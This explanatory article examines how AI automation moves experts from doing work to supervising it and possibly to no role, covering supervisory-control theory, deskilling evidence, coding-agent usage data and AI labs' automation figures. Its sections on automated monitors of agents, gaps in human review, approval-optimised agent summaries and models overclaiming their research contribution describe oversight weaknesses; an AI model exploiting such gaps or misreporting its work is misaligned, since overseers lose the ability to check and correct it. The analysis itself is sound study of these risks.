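# Human disempowerment through AI automation: from doing work, to supervising it, to having no part in it

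## What does it mean to move from doing work to supervising it?

Human disempowerment through AI automation is the possibility that people lose control over their work, and in time over their societies, as AI systems take over skilled tasks. In the usual account, experts begin by doing the work, then supervise a system that does it, and may end with no part in it. People disagree about how far skilled work will follow this path, and about whether reaching its end would be a loss or a liberation. Much of the vocabulary is older than today's AI and comes from engineers who studied pilots, power-plant operators and factory workers.

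A machinist at a manual mill turns handwheels to push a block of metal against a spinning cutter, and judges by sound and feel how fast to go. With computer numerical control (CNC), a program guides the cut, while the machinist sets up the job, watches the mill run and stops it when something goes wrong. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), a study of companies experimenting with generative AI, compares this change with one now happening in customer service, where some representatives oversee a customer's conversation with a bot instead of talking to the customer themselves. Like the machinist, these representatives still have jobs and can still affect how things turn out.

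### Supervisory control and the levels of automation

Engineers use the term supervisory control for work in which a person sets goals for an automated process, watches it and intervenes, instead of carrying it out. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop held for the US National Research Council, adds a technical condition. The computer must itself close a control loop, sensing the effects of its actions and correcting them without waiting for the person. An autopilot meets this condition, but a power drill does not. The report also allows a looser sense, which covers computers that turn an operator's commands into detailed actions without reporting back at once.

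Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studied supervision for decades, divides it into six functions in *Automation*: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. For the machinist these could mean choosing the order of the cuts, writing the program, watching it run, working out why a surface comes out rough, stopping the mill, and changing the program for the next batch. A machinist who does all six still uses most of the old job's skills. If someone in an office writes the programs, the machinist on the shop floor may have little left to do beyond monitoring the mill and pressing a stop button. Both machinists could fairly be called supervisors, so we can't tell from the title alone how much of the old job a person has kept.

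The standard way to describe how far automation has gone is a ladder of ten levels, which Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, drew up for remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, the reprint of an essay from the late 1980s, gives a shorter version with six steps:

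1. The person does the whole task.
2. The computer suggests actions, recommends one, and has it carried out if the person approves.
3. The computer has its choice carried out at a set time unless the person objects.
4. The machine decides and acts, and has to report what it did.
5. The machine decides and acts, and reports only if it judges that the person should know.
6. The machine decides and acts, and ignores the person.

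The largest change is probably between steps 2 and 3. If the person does nothing, the action is not carried out at step 2, but it goes ahead at step 3. A tired or overloaded supervisor therefore slows the work down at step 2 and lets everything through at step 3. The problem at step 5 is different, because the person may still have the power to intervene but sees only the information the machine provides.

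In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the ladder by dividing a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can be automated to a different level. A hospital's software might collect and analyse scans with almost no human involvement while a doctor makes every treatment decision, so no single level describes how automated the work is. The ladder can also mislead by suggesting that every step up takes control away from the person. A CNC machinist no longer controls the cutter's movement from moment to moment, but can produce curves that few people could cut by hand, and in that respect has more control over the finished part than before.

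### Four stages in one expert's task

For most purposes four stages are enough. The person does the work with tools, approves each step, watches and intervenes, or is absent.

A lawyer's client wants to buy a company, and the lawyer has to find the clauses in its several thousand contracts that let the other party cancel if the company changes owners. Document review is one of the main legal uses of generative AI that Armstrong and Shah observed, and the firms wanted lawyers to review what the software had processed instead of searching by hand. Suppose the lawyer's firm uses an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself and uses tools such as a browser or a code editor.

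| Stage | Steps on the six-step ladder | The lawyer's part in the contract review |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work with tools | 1 | Reads the contracts, using a search program to find likely passages, and decides what each clause means |
| Approves each step | 2 | Accepts or corrects the agent's reading of each clause before it goes into the report |
| Watches and intervenes | 3 and 4 | Follows the agent's progress through the whole set, samples the results, and stops or redoes the work if they look wrong |
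| Is absent | 6 | None: the agent sends its report straight to the client, or to another agent that negotiates the price |

Step 5 is on the border between supervising work and having no part in it. A lawyer who sees only the contracts the agent flags is supervising those contracts but has no part in reviewing the rest.

A lawyer who approves each step is a "human in the loop" in the strict sense that a person must approve or correct the system's decisions before they take effect. Many writers use the phrase more loosely. Armstrong and Shah apply it to supervisors of automated systems in general, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) includes anyone who actively takes part in a system's operation, even by labelling data. The latter paper traces the idea to separate traditions: aviation, where the human is there to prevent harm; the debate over autonomous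 weapons, where the human authorises grave actions; and machine learning, where the human's responses help train the model. Someone who clicks "allow" when an agent asks for permission may be doing all three, and is usually also the user who wants the job finished. The strict sense is worth keeping because approving a decision beforehand is a different power from correcting it afterwards.

A task is fully automated when no human does, approves or routinely checks it. Someone may still be able to step in, as the lawyer could by opening the file, so the change from supervision to full automation is easy to miss. A firm might have a lawyer check one contract in ten, then one in a hundred, then only the ones a client complains about, without anyone deciding to remove the lawyer. The firm might also return to closer supervision after an expensive mistake, by requiring a lawyer to approve every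 clause.

### What people can lose, and when

As AI takes over a person's work, they can lose the task itself, their say over the result, and the wider influence that comes from being needed. These losses can happen separately, and treating them as one causes a good deal of confusion.

People who move from doing work to supervising it usually lose the task first. Zuboff (1981) describes an airline pilot whose employer chose him for his intelligence, strength and stamina, and who now monitors computer controls that make the flight decisions. On a good flight he should have nothing to do, and he is bored and angry. He no longer flies the aircraft, though he may still be responsible for it. Sheridan, who favoured the technology, warned that supervisors could become alienated in several ways. They might lose their skills and with them part of their identity, fail to understand what the machine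 would do next, come to feel inferior to it or enslaved by it, or stop taking responsibility for what it did.

People can lose their say over the result long before they are absent from the process. Approving a decision well requires understanding it, and automation can erode the skill and awareness a supervisor needs in order to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. Meaningful participation, as opposed to merely formal participation, is taking part in an activity so that one's understanding and choices affect the result. For example, a lawyer participates meaningfully by noticing that the agent overlooked an exception two pages further on and correcting the entry. Accepting four hundred entries in an afternoon without opening a contract is only formal participation, although the log may look the same in both cases.

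People can also keep making decisions about work they no longer do. The client in this example has never read the contracts but decides how much risk is acceptable and whether to buy. Sheridan thought the last role left to people might be similar, deciding what is good and what is not, and he knew of nobody who claimed that a computer could do it. If he was right, people could lose the task and still make the most important decisions. But someone who decides on goals without understanding the work depends on other people, or on machines, to describe the options.

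Skilled workers have wider influence because employers, clients and governments need them. They can ask for more pay, refuse an order, strike or leave. They can keep this bargaining power even after losing any real say over the result. If the law requires a licensed lawyer's signature, for example, even a lawyer who signs without reading can bargain. The power can also disappear while people still do the work. In an economy that needed no carpenters, people could still make furniture for pleasure, but nobody would have to make concessions to them to get a table.

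For society as a whole, disempowerment means losing the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. Experts who lose one task may not be disempowered, since other work may pay as well and give them as much influence. The harder case is AI replacing most people in most roles. According to the gradual disempowerment thesis, humanity could then lose its influence step by step without any AI seizing power. Some research on chatbots uses the word differently. Mitchell and colleagues cite work on "disempowerment patterns" in conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, where the term refers to users whose beliefs, values or actions drift away from reality, which could happen even to people who keep their jobs and votes.

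### Early versions of the worry

E. M. Forster wrote about this subject well before engineers did. In his story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live in separate cells and rely on a worldwide Machine for food, air, light and conversation. They serve it with "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence". The better a man knows his own duties, the less he understands his neighbour's, and nobody alive understands the whole Machine. When the music develops a fault, the main character complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which forwards the complaint. After a while she hears the noise as part of the tune. People also get used to mouldy artificial fruit and stinking bath water. Then the beds stop arriving, the Committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair, and eventually everything fails.

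Nobody in Forster's story seizes power. The Central Committee announces each change, but Forster writes that it no more caused the changes than kings had caused earlier wars. The story is fiction, not evidence, but it describes how specialised duties can remain after general understanding has gone and nobody is left who could repair the system. Forster's disaster depends on the Machine breaking down, whereas many later writers worry about systems that keep working well and leave people with no influence over them.

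The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, argued that a machine does not necessarily remain subject to its makers just because they built it, contrary to popular belief. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, noted that checkers programs could already beat the people who had programmed them after ten to twenty hours of play and training. He accepted that people might eventually be able to understand any machine, but he argued that a machine that works much faster than they do can finish a task long before anyone understands how it did so. Human criticism would then come too late to be useful.

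Wiener also pointed out that an operator may have a working off switch and not know when to use it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles may be unable to stand because he cannot sense his body's position. Wiener also imagined the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, who goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory does exactly what its program requires, and the owner always has the authority to stop it, but he doesn't know in time that he should.

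Engineers who worked on supervisory control were often more confident that people would keep a role. Sheridan and Hennessy concluded that such systems can never be completely closed, because the human supervisor must be able to set subgoals. Sheridan went further and wrote that automation has not replaced people "and never will", since people and machines together do better than either alone. The claim about closed systems is close to true by definition, because a system without a person who sets goals is no longer supervisory control. Whether organisations will keep using supervisory control is an empirical question, and Sheridan's reason for expecting them to holds only while the person improves the result.

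Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, considered the opposite possibility in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Wired, April 2000). He quoted a passage that had troubled him, headed "The New Luddite Challenge", by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombing campaign killed three people. *Bill Joy's Fears* (Kilty, 2000), a critical reply, also identifies Kaczynski's manifesto as the source. Kaczynski's crimes have no bearing on whether his reasoning holds. He supposes that computer scientists build machines that can do everything better than people, and considers two cases.

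Kaczynski described two possible futures. In one, the machines make all their own decisions. He thought people would accept more and more of the machines' decisions because these gave better results, until society became too complex for humans to run and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. He did not expect people to hand over power on purpose, or machines to seize it. In the other, a small elite still supervises the machines, but most people lose their influence and live at the elite's mercy because it no longer needs their work.

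## How far have experts already become supervisors?

In most professions, experts still do the work with AI as a tool, or check AI drafts. Many programmers and AI researchers have gone further and now give an agent a task, then review what it did. Nobody has measured the change across a whole economy. The best evidence comes from interviews at large companies, usage logs kept by a maker of coding agents, and easily misread percentages that AI companies publish about their own work.

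### Ordinary companies

Between 2023 and 2025, Armstrong and Shah's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) interviewed people at more than twenty companies whose main business is not AI. The companies came from four industry groups: healthcare and life sciences; retail; finance, insurance and real estate; and manufacturing. The group also met with more than fifty companies and other organisations. Across the uses of generative AI that the group saw, workers were moving from doing a task to supervising it.

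At Mass General Brigham, a network of research hospitals, software drafted replies to patients' messages for doctors and nurses to edit. Bristol Myers Squibb, a drug company, wanted software to draft parts of its applications to regulators. Staff who assemble an application normally have to find colleagues in different specialities and ask for their input. The software instead uses documents those colleagues have already written to predict what they would say. Lawyers have a similar role when they check what software has extracted from contracts. All of these people approve or correct the output before anyone acts on it, which is the second of the four stages.

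Sometimes the software takes over one person's work and a different person supervises it. Mass General Brigham had earlier tried sending recordings of patient visits to an office abroad, where staff wrote up the notes for the doctor to check. The new tool writes the notes instead, so the doctor still checks a draft but the staff abroad lose the task. Armstrong and Shah don't say what happened to them.

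Some tasks were already done without human approval. In human resources and customer service, several systems answered routine questions automatically and passed the harder ones to staff. Unless someone samples the automatic answers, people have no part in the routine questions but still answer the harder ones themselves. An employee's job can therefore include both the first stage and the last while its title stays the same.

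Supervisory jobs vary widely in quality. Armstrong and Shah point out that people who run nuclear plants or aircraft usually have interesting, well-paid and intense jobs, whereas people who mind automated machines in factories often earn less, and employers struggle to fill those posts. They see a similar range emerging around generative AI, where some people will spend their days on the tedious work of checking machine-written text, and others will interpret results and work out what has gone wrong.

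The study found no consistent effect on the skill that jobs require. A shop assistant using a chatbot with stock information can answer questions that used to need a manager, so that job may now require less knowledge. But a doctor needs to know what a proper medical note looks like to check one quickly. The drug applications are an even clearer case. A novice could assemble one with help from colleagues they trusted, but not with an AI tool, because they would have no way to tell when the tool was wrong.

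These findings are better evidence for the direction of change than for its size. The companies were mostly large and long-established, and many of the people interviewed were managers rather than the staff whose jobs had changed. The group did check the interviews against a large survey of workers from late 2023. Many of the uses the study describes were plans or pilots. At one insurer, staff proposed more than 300 uses in 2023, and the company put about thirty into operation. Google's Digital Future Initiative helped fund the study.

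Armstrong and Shah saw no significant layoffs linked to generative AI, but they noted slower hiring of junior programmers. They add that three years of slow change can't be used to predict the next three. AI agents arrived only near the end of their research, and they regarded agents as a modest advance on older office software that repeats a fixed series of clicks and hands unusual cases to a person. This view is probably the most outdated part of the study, at least for programming.

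### Programmers who let the agent run

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks permission before it edits a file or runs a command. Users can approve each action or switch to automatic approval, and can interrupt at any time. Logs of these choices show people moving from approving each step to watching and intervening.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.

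The people who trust the agent more also stop it more often, which is what we should expect if they are changing how they supervise it. Someone who approves every action can prevent a mistake by refusing permission, and has little need to interrupt. Once they stop approving each action, they can only interrupt. We can't tell from these trends whether the new method works as well without knowing how many errors each group missed. People who distrust the tool may also give it up, which would leave a more trusting group among the long-term users. The approval data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so even the "experienced" users had used the tool for a few months at most.

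Agents are also working for longer before they stop. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that the longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The growth was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, so the company infers that its models could already work with more autonomy than people gave them. If so, how much people delegate depends on their trust and habits as well as on what the agent can do.

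People who delegate this much still decide what the agent should do. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction. At least in this setting, expertise remained useful because it made delegation more productive.

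Both sets of figures come from interactive sessions, in which a person is present by definition, so they would not include an agent that a company's server starts every night with nobody watching. They can show programmers moving from approval to monitoring, but they don't measure how much programming now happens with no person involved. Anthropic also sells the product it is measuring, although few others have logs on this scale.

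Most software teams have a second checkpoint. When a programmer or an agent submits a proposed change, known as a pull request, a colleague reviews it before it becomes part of the product. So a programmer may let an agent write freely and still have to approve the result. This check is now under strain, and Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, calls review the next bottleneck.

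Counting how many changes a firm later reverts, or undoes, can miss harm from hurried review, because people revert a change only when they notice a fault and consider it bad enough to undo the whole change. Hurried reviewers could let through clumsy or poorly understood code that nobody reverts for years. The order to double output may also have encouraged developers to split their work into smaller requests, in which case their real output did not double.

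Programmers may have kept so large a role because producing code was only part of their job. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, divides software work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging it, and delivering it, which includes understanding the code well enough to take responsibility for it. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, estimates that the middle part was only about a third of the work, and argues that AI is shrinking that part while the other two may be growing. He compares the new role to a crane operator's, in which the machine does the heavy lifting and the person stays in control. The comparison fits less well if AI produces code faster than the programmer can understand it.

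### What the AI companies' percentages count

Anthropic and Google have both published figures on how much of their own work AI does. The figures differ widely, largely because the companies measured different things.

The highest figure measures how much code AI wrote. According to an Infobae report on Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The share was above 80% in May, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and in the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. Code counts as Claude's in this measure even if an engineer specified the change in detail, rejected two versions and tested a third.

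Anthropic also tracked how many lines of code each engineer added per day. The number stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code itself instead of suggesting passages for an engineer to copy and paste, and climbed faster in 2026, when the models began to work alone for longer. Lines of code are a poor measure of value but a reasonable measure of how much there is to review. As each engineer adds more code, there is less time to check each line. The Decoder reported that human review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

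Anthropic estimates a much lower figure, with Claude leading 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this as one of several numbers that would let the public see how far AI is building its own successors. The estimate uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise.

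IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index, describes how Anthropic built it. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out these tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels of AI involvement. Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none of it was fully autonomous.

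The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months is large, but its size depends on where the scale sets the boundary between collaborating and leading. If a large share of tasks was just below that boundary in February, a moderate improvement could have moved many of them across it at once. The ratings are also Claude's judgements of Claude's own contribution. Using a separate model as the judge guards against some errors, but not against a bias that both models share.

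The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI generates three quarters of the company's new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and that human developers then review it. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, still needed a human to steer the work or contribute to it.

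| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026: over 90% | Code contributions that Claude wrote | Who decided what to build, and how closely anyone read the code |
| Anthropic, August 2026: 26% | Research and development work that Claude led, as rated by Claude | Whether human judges would give the same ratings |
| Google: 75% | New code that AI generated and developers then reviewed | How thorough the review was |
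| Google DeepMind, October 2026: about 88% | Code changes that needed a person to steer or contribute | How much the person did in each case |

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to repair a fault, explains why its first attempt won't do, and accepts the second. That change would count as AI-written in Anthropic's 90% and Google's 75%. It would also count towards DeepMind's 88%, because a person steered it, and it would probably count as collaboration in Anthropic's index. The remaining 12% at DeepMind and Anthropic's 26% don't show that Anthropic is twice as automated, because DeepMind was counting code changes, while Anthropic was rating a much wider range of research tasks. Work that Claude "leads" can also still involve a human supervisor.

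These percentages don't measure how much faster the research goes. Anthropic judged in its August 2026 risk report, as described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Google found no significant speedup in AI research and development as a whole, and concluded that some components were becoming automated while humans remained involved.

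A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Gemini development at Google DeepMind, sounded more impressed. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports him as saying that agents now control part of the lab's computing budget and choose and run their own experiments for the next Gemini model. The lab has not disclosed how large that part is, and Kavukcuoglu said that full recursive self-improvement was still far off. The agents' contribution may have grown since October, or he may have been using "recursive self-improvement" loosely. The October finding probably deserves more weight than a remark in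 an interview, but agents that choose experiments and control part of the computing budget are doing more than writing code on request.

### Machines that watch the agents

People can't watch everything agents do at this scale, and at Anthropic other software does most of the monitoring. IT之家 describes two systems. The first checks an agent's actions before they take effect and can block them. In August 2026 it processed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. The second examines what agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about fifty of the most urgent reach a human reviewer.

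The human reviewers therefore see about one flagged transcript in two thousand. This resembles the step on Sheridan's ladder at which the machine reports only if it decides the person should know, except that here a different system decides. The engineers who gave the agents their tasks may also look at the results, so people may read more than fifty transcripts in total. But the company's security staff depend on automated filters to select what they review. If both the agent and the filter miss a problem, these reviewers will probably never see it.

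People still seem to matter most for new ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether agents can carry out a research project from beginning to end. The agents had to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper by human researchers, which the models had never seen. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempts achieved only 15% of the improvement in the paper. These early results cover a single technique, and a published success is a demanding standard because most human research ideas fail too. The article's subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", is also a reason for caution about any index in which models grade their own contribution.

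Anthropic rates about a quarter of its AI research and development as having reached the stage where people watch and intervene. It rates most of the rest as joint work, in which people still approve or contribute to individual steps. DeepMind's figure suggests that people take an active part in most code changes there, though it does not separate approving from watching.

### Radiologists and translators

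Radiology is the standard example of a profession that was supposed to disappear. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them. Armstrong and Shah note that the technology has since improved and the number of radiologists has grown. Narayanan adds that radiologists are adopting AI enthusiastically, so resistance to it doesn't explain the growth. He attributes the growth to people wanting more of a task when it becomes faster and cheaper. A hospital that can read scans more cheaply, for example, may order more of them.

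In the hospitals that Armstrong and Shah studied, AI had long helped detect cancer and other illnesses. Some doctors used generative AI for diagnosis and others didn't, and the hospitals did not coordinate its use. The radiologists there are mostly still doing the work with better tools, which is the first stage. Doctors at the same hospitals were also approving notes and messages written by AI, so they were closer to supervising in their paperwork than in their medical work.

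Translation is a harder test because, according to Narayanan, machine translation was almost as good as human translation nearly a decade ago. Yet he says the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable, and forecasters expect it to remain so over the next decade. Part of his explanation is that people could want an almost unlimited amount of text translated, into almost any number of languages.

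This is good evidence that a profession can survive after a machine becomes able to do its central task, but weaker evidence about what the professionals now do. An employment count doesn't distinguish a translator who works from a blank page from one who corrects machine drafts all day, or show what either earns per page. Paid translators probably range from doing the work to supervising it, depending on the text and the client. Much other translation is fully automated, as when a browser translates a foreign website for a reader and nobody checks the result. Most of those readers would never have hired a translator, so full automation could spread through much of the field while the number of translators barely changed.

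## Can people who no longer do the work still supervise it?

Translators who correct machine drafts learned their trade by translating, and most programmers who now supervise an agent used to write the code themselves. They can supervise because they recognise mistakes and know how to fix them. That ability may fade once they stop doing the daily work, and people who start their careers as supervisors may never acquire it. The evidence is fairly good for learners, but thin and disputed for experienced workers.

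### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument that automation undermines its own supervisors. It considers industrial plants in which a computer controls the process and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can. This leaves people with the tasks that the designers can't work out how to automate, which may not add up to a sensible job.

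Automation takes away the practice that maintains an operator's skill. When experienced operators change the setting of a process, they make few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new level. Novices overcorrect, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has only monitored the process for a long time may have become a novice again. Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. She doubted that classroom lessons could replace this practice, since people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens.

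Operators of an automated plant need their skill most when they have to take over, because by then something has usually gone wrong and they have to take unusual actions. They also don't have a feel for what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get that feel. Operators who take over in an emergency may not have that much time.

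Careful watching can't make up for the lost practice, because people are bad at watching for long. Experiments on vigilance have shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't effectively monitor a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but someone still has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. The automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

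Even a perfectly alert operator could not keep up with the computer's speed, the problem Wiener had raised. The computer also takes more factors into account than a person can, so nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, which Bainbridge called an impossible task.

Automation may still make plants safer overall, because a system that rarely fails may do less harm with a rusty operator than a manual system does with a practised one. But Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training to keep operators able to take over. Some operators seem to have wanted to keep control for themselves. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

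### Losing track and trusting too much

Supervisors can miss an error because they haven't followed what was happening, because they defer to the machine, or because they no longer have the skill to spot it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) distinguishes these problems, which is useful because they need different remedies. A clearer display may help someone who has lost track of what is happening, but not someone who has forgotten how to diagnose a fault.

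Researchers call losing track of what an automated system is doing the out-of-the-loop problem. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris demonstrated it in 1995 with a navigation task that people did with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human expertise. When the system failed, poor awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions. People stayed more aware if they had kept more control while the system was working. The problem can develop within minutes, even in someone whose skills are intact.

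The crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in January 1992 may be an example of pilots who knew how to fly a descent but did not notice that the autopilot was flying a different one. The autopilot let them set the descent either as an angle or as a speed. They may have meant to set an angle of 3.3 degrees, which at approach speed means losing roughly 800 feet a minute. In the other mode, nearly the same digits on the display meant 3,300 feet a minute. The aircraft descended about four times too fast and hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. SA Technologies, Endsley's research company, lists the crash as a possible mode error, in which the crew is mistaken about which mode the automation is in. The pilots died, so this account of what they intended is a reconstruction.

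Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong. People overlook problems that the system doesn't flag, and they follow its bad advice. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who found the bias in experts as well as beginners and reported that training and instructions had not prevented it. This is discouraging because a supervisor can have the necessary skill and still not use it.

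### Approving what agents do

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents combine these problems and add some of their own. A user who wants the job finished must also judge whether each step is accurate and safe, and what it might lead to. After an agent has asked for permission enough times, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue.

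Even users who try to pay attention would struggle to follow an agent properly. They would have to read its reasoning, its plans, the tools it chooses, the instructions it gives them and its exchanges with other agents, all of which appear faster than anyone can review them. Users therefore take shortcuts. In interviews that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

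Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor oversight could make later oversight worse. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and often judge agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users reject their work. If a tired user approves a plan because its summary reads well, the developer counts the approval as a success. Training then favours confident summaries and simplified plans, which the next tired user will find even easier to approve. This can happen without anyone intending it if developers optimise for approval and users approve without checking.

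Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiments, and the studies they cite support some parts of the argument much better than others. Decades of experiments support automation bias and the out-of-the-loop problem, though mostly with older kinds of automation. The evidence about coding agents comes largely from interviews and from developers' complaints that supervising has become mind-numbing. One often-cited study measured weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, but it had 54 participants, and only 18 returned for the last session. Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential" and offer no measurement of it in a working product.

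Their slogan, "oversight degrades the overseer", therefore goes further than their evidence. An afternoon of approving requests may well dull someone's attention, but whether a year of it leaves a programmer less able to find faults is a separate question. Testing that would mean taking the agent away and seeing how well the programmer finds faults without it.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives users a page to evaluate, whereas users must authorise an agent's actions while it is still working. They also argue that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. Their reply shows that people have a harder job to adapt to, but not that they can't adapt. Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often, which could be due to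 adaptation or fatigue.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. But they point out that users seldom study explanations closely, and that an explanation can be wrong or make people trust the system too much.

### Doctors who switch the AI off

Colonoscopy provides the best-known test of what happens when experts go back to working without AI. An endoscopist uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) asked whether endoscopists who had got used to the software found fewer adenomas without it.

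Four Polish centres introduced the software at the end of 2021 as part of a trial in which it came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before and 22.4% after. If the software caused the whole difference, about one patient in seventeen had an adenoma that these doctors would previously have found but now missed.

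But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The new patients may have differed in ways the records don't show. Busier doctors may also have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The fall in detection rates remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex. But it was largest in the centres that had started with the highest rates, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that some of those rates may have been high by chance and would have fallen anyway.

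Some of the study's other results fit poorly with a loss of skill. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination after AI was introduced as before, although these were too rare to provide a sensitive test. When the software was on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they found before they had any AI. That gap could be chance, but we would expect a similar gap if the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

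Three months is also very little time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues similarly argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to have changed for unrelated reasons. Their explanation is that people who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less while the software was on. If this is right, "deskilling" is a misleading word for what happened, because the doctors could still have found the adenomas if they had looked as carefully as before.

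*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which reviews the objections, calls the Polish result a "contested first signal". *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no decline. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. This measure correlates with adenoma detection but doesn't require a laboratory test, so the Norwegian and Polish rates in the table are not directly comparable.

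| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. The estimates are precise enough to make a lasting fall as large as the Polish one unlikely, but they can't rule out a small one. The less experienced doctors' results are also hard to interpret, because they had gained more than a year of experience by the last phase and might have been expected to improve. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

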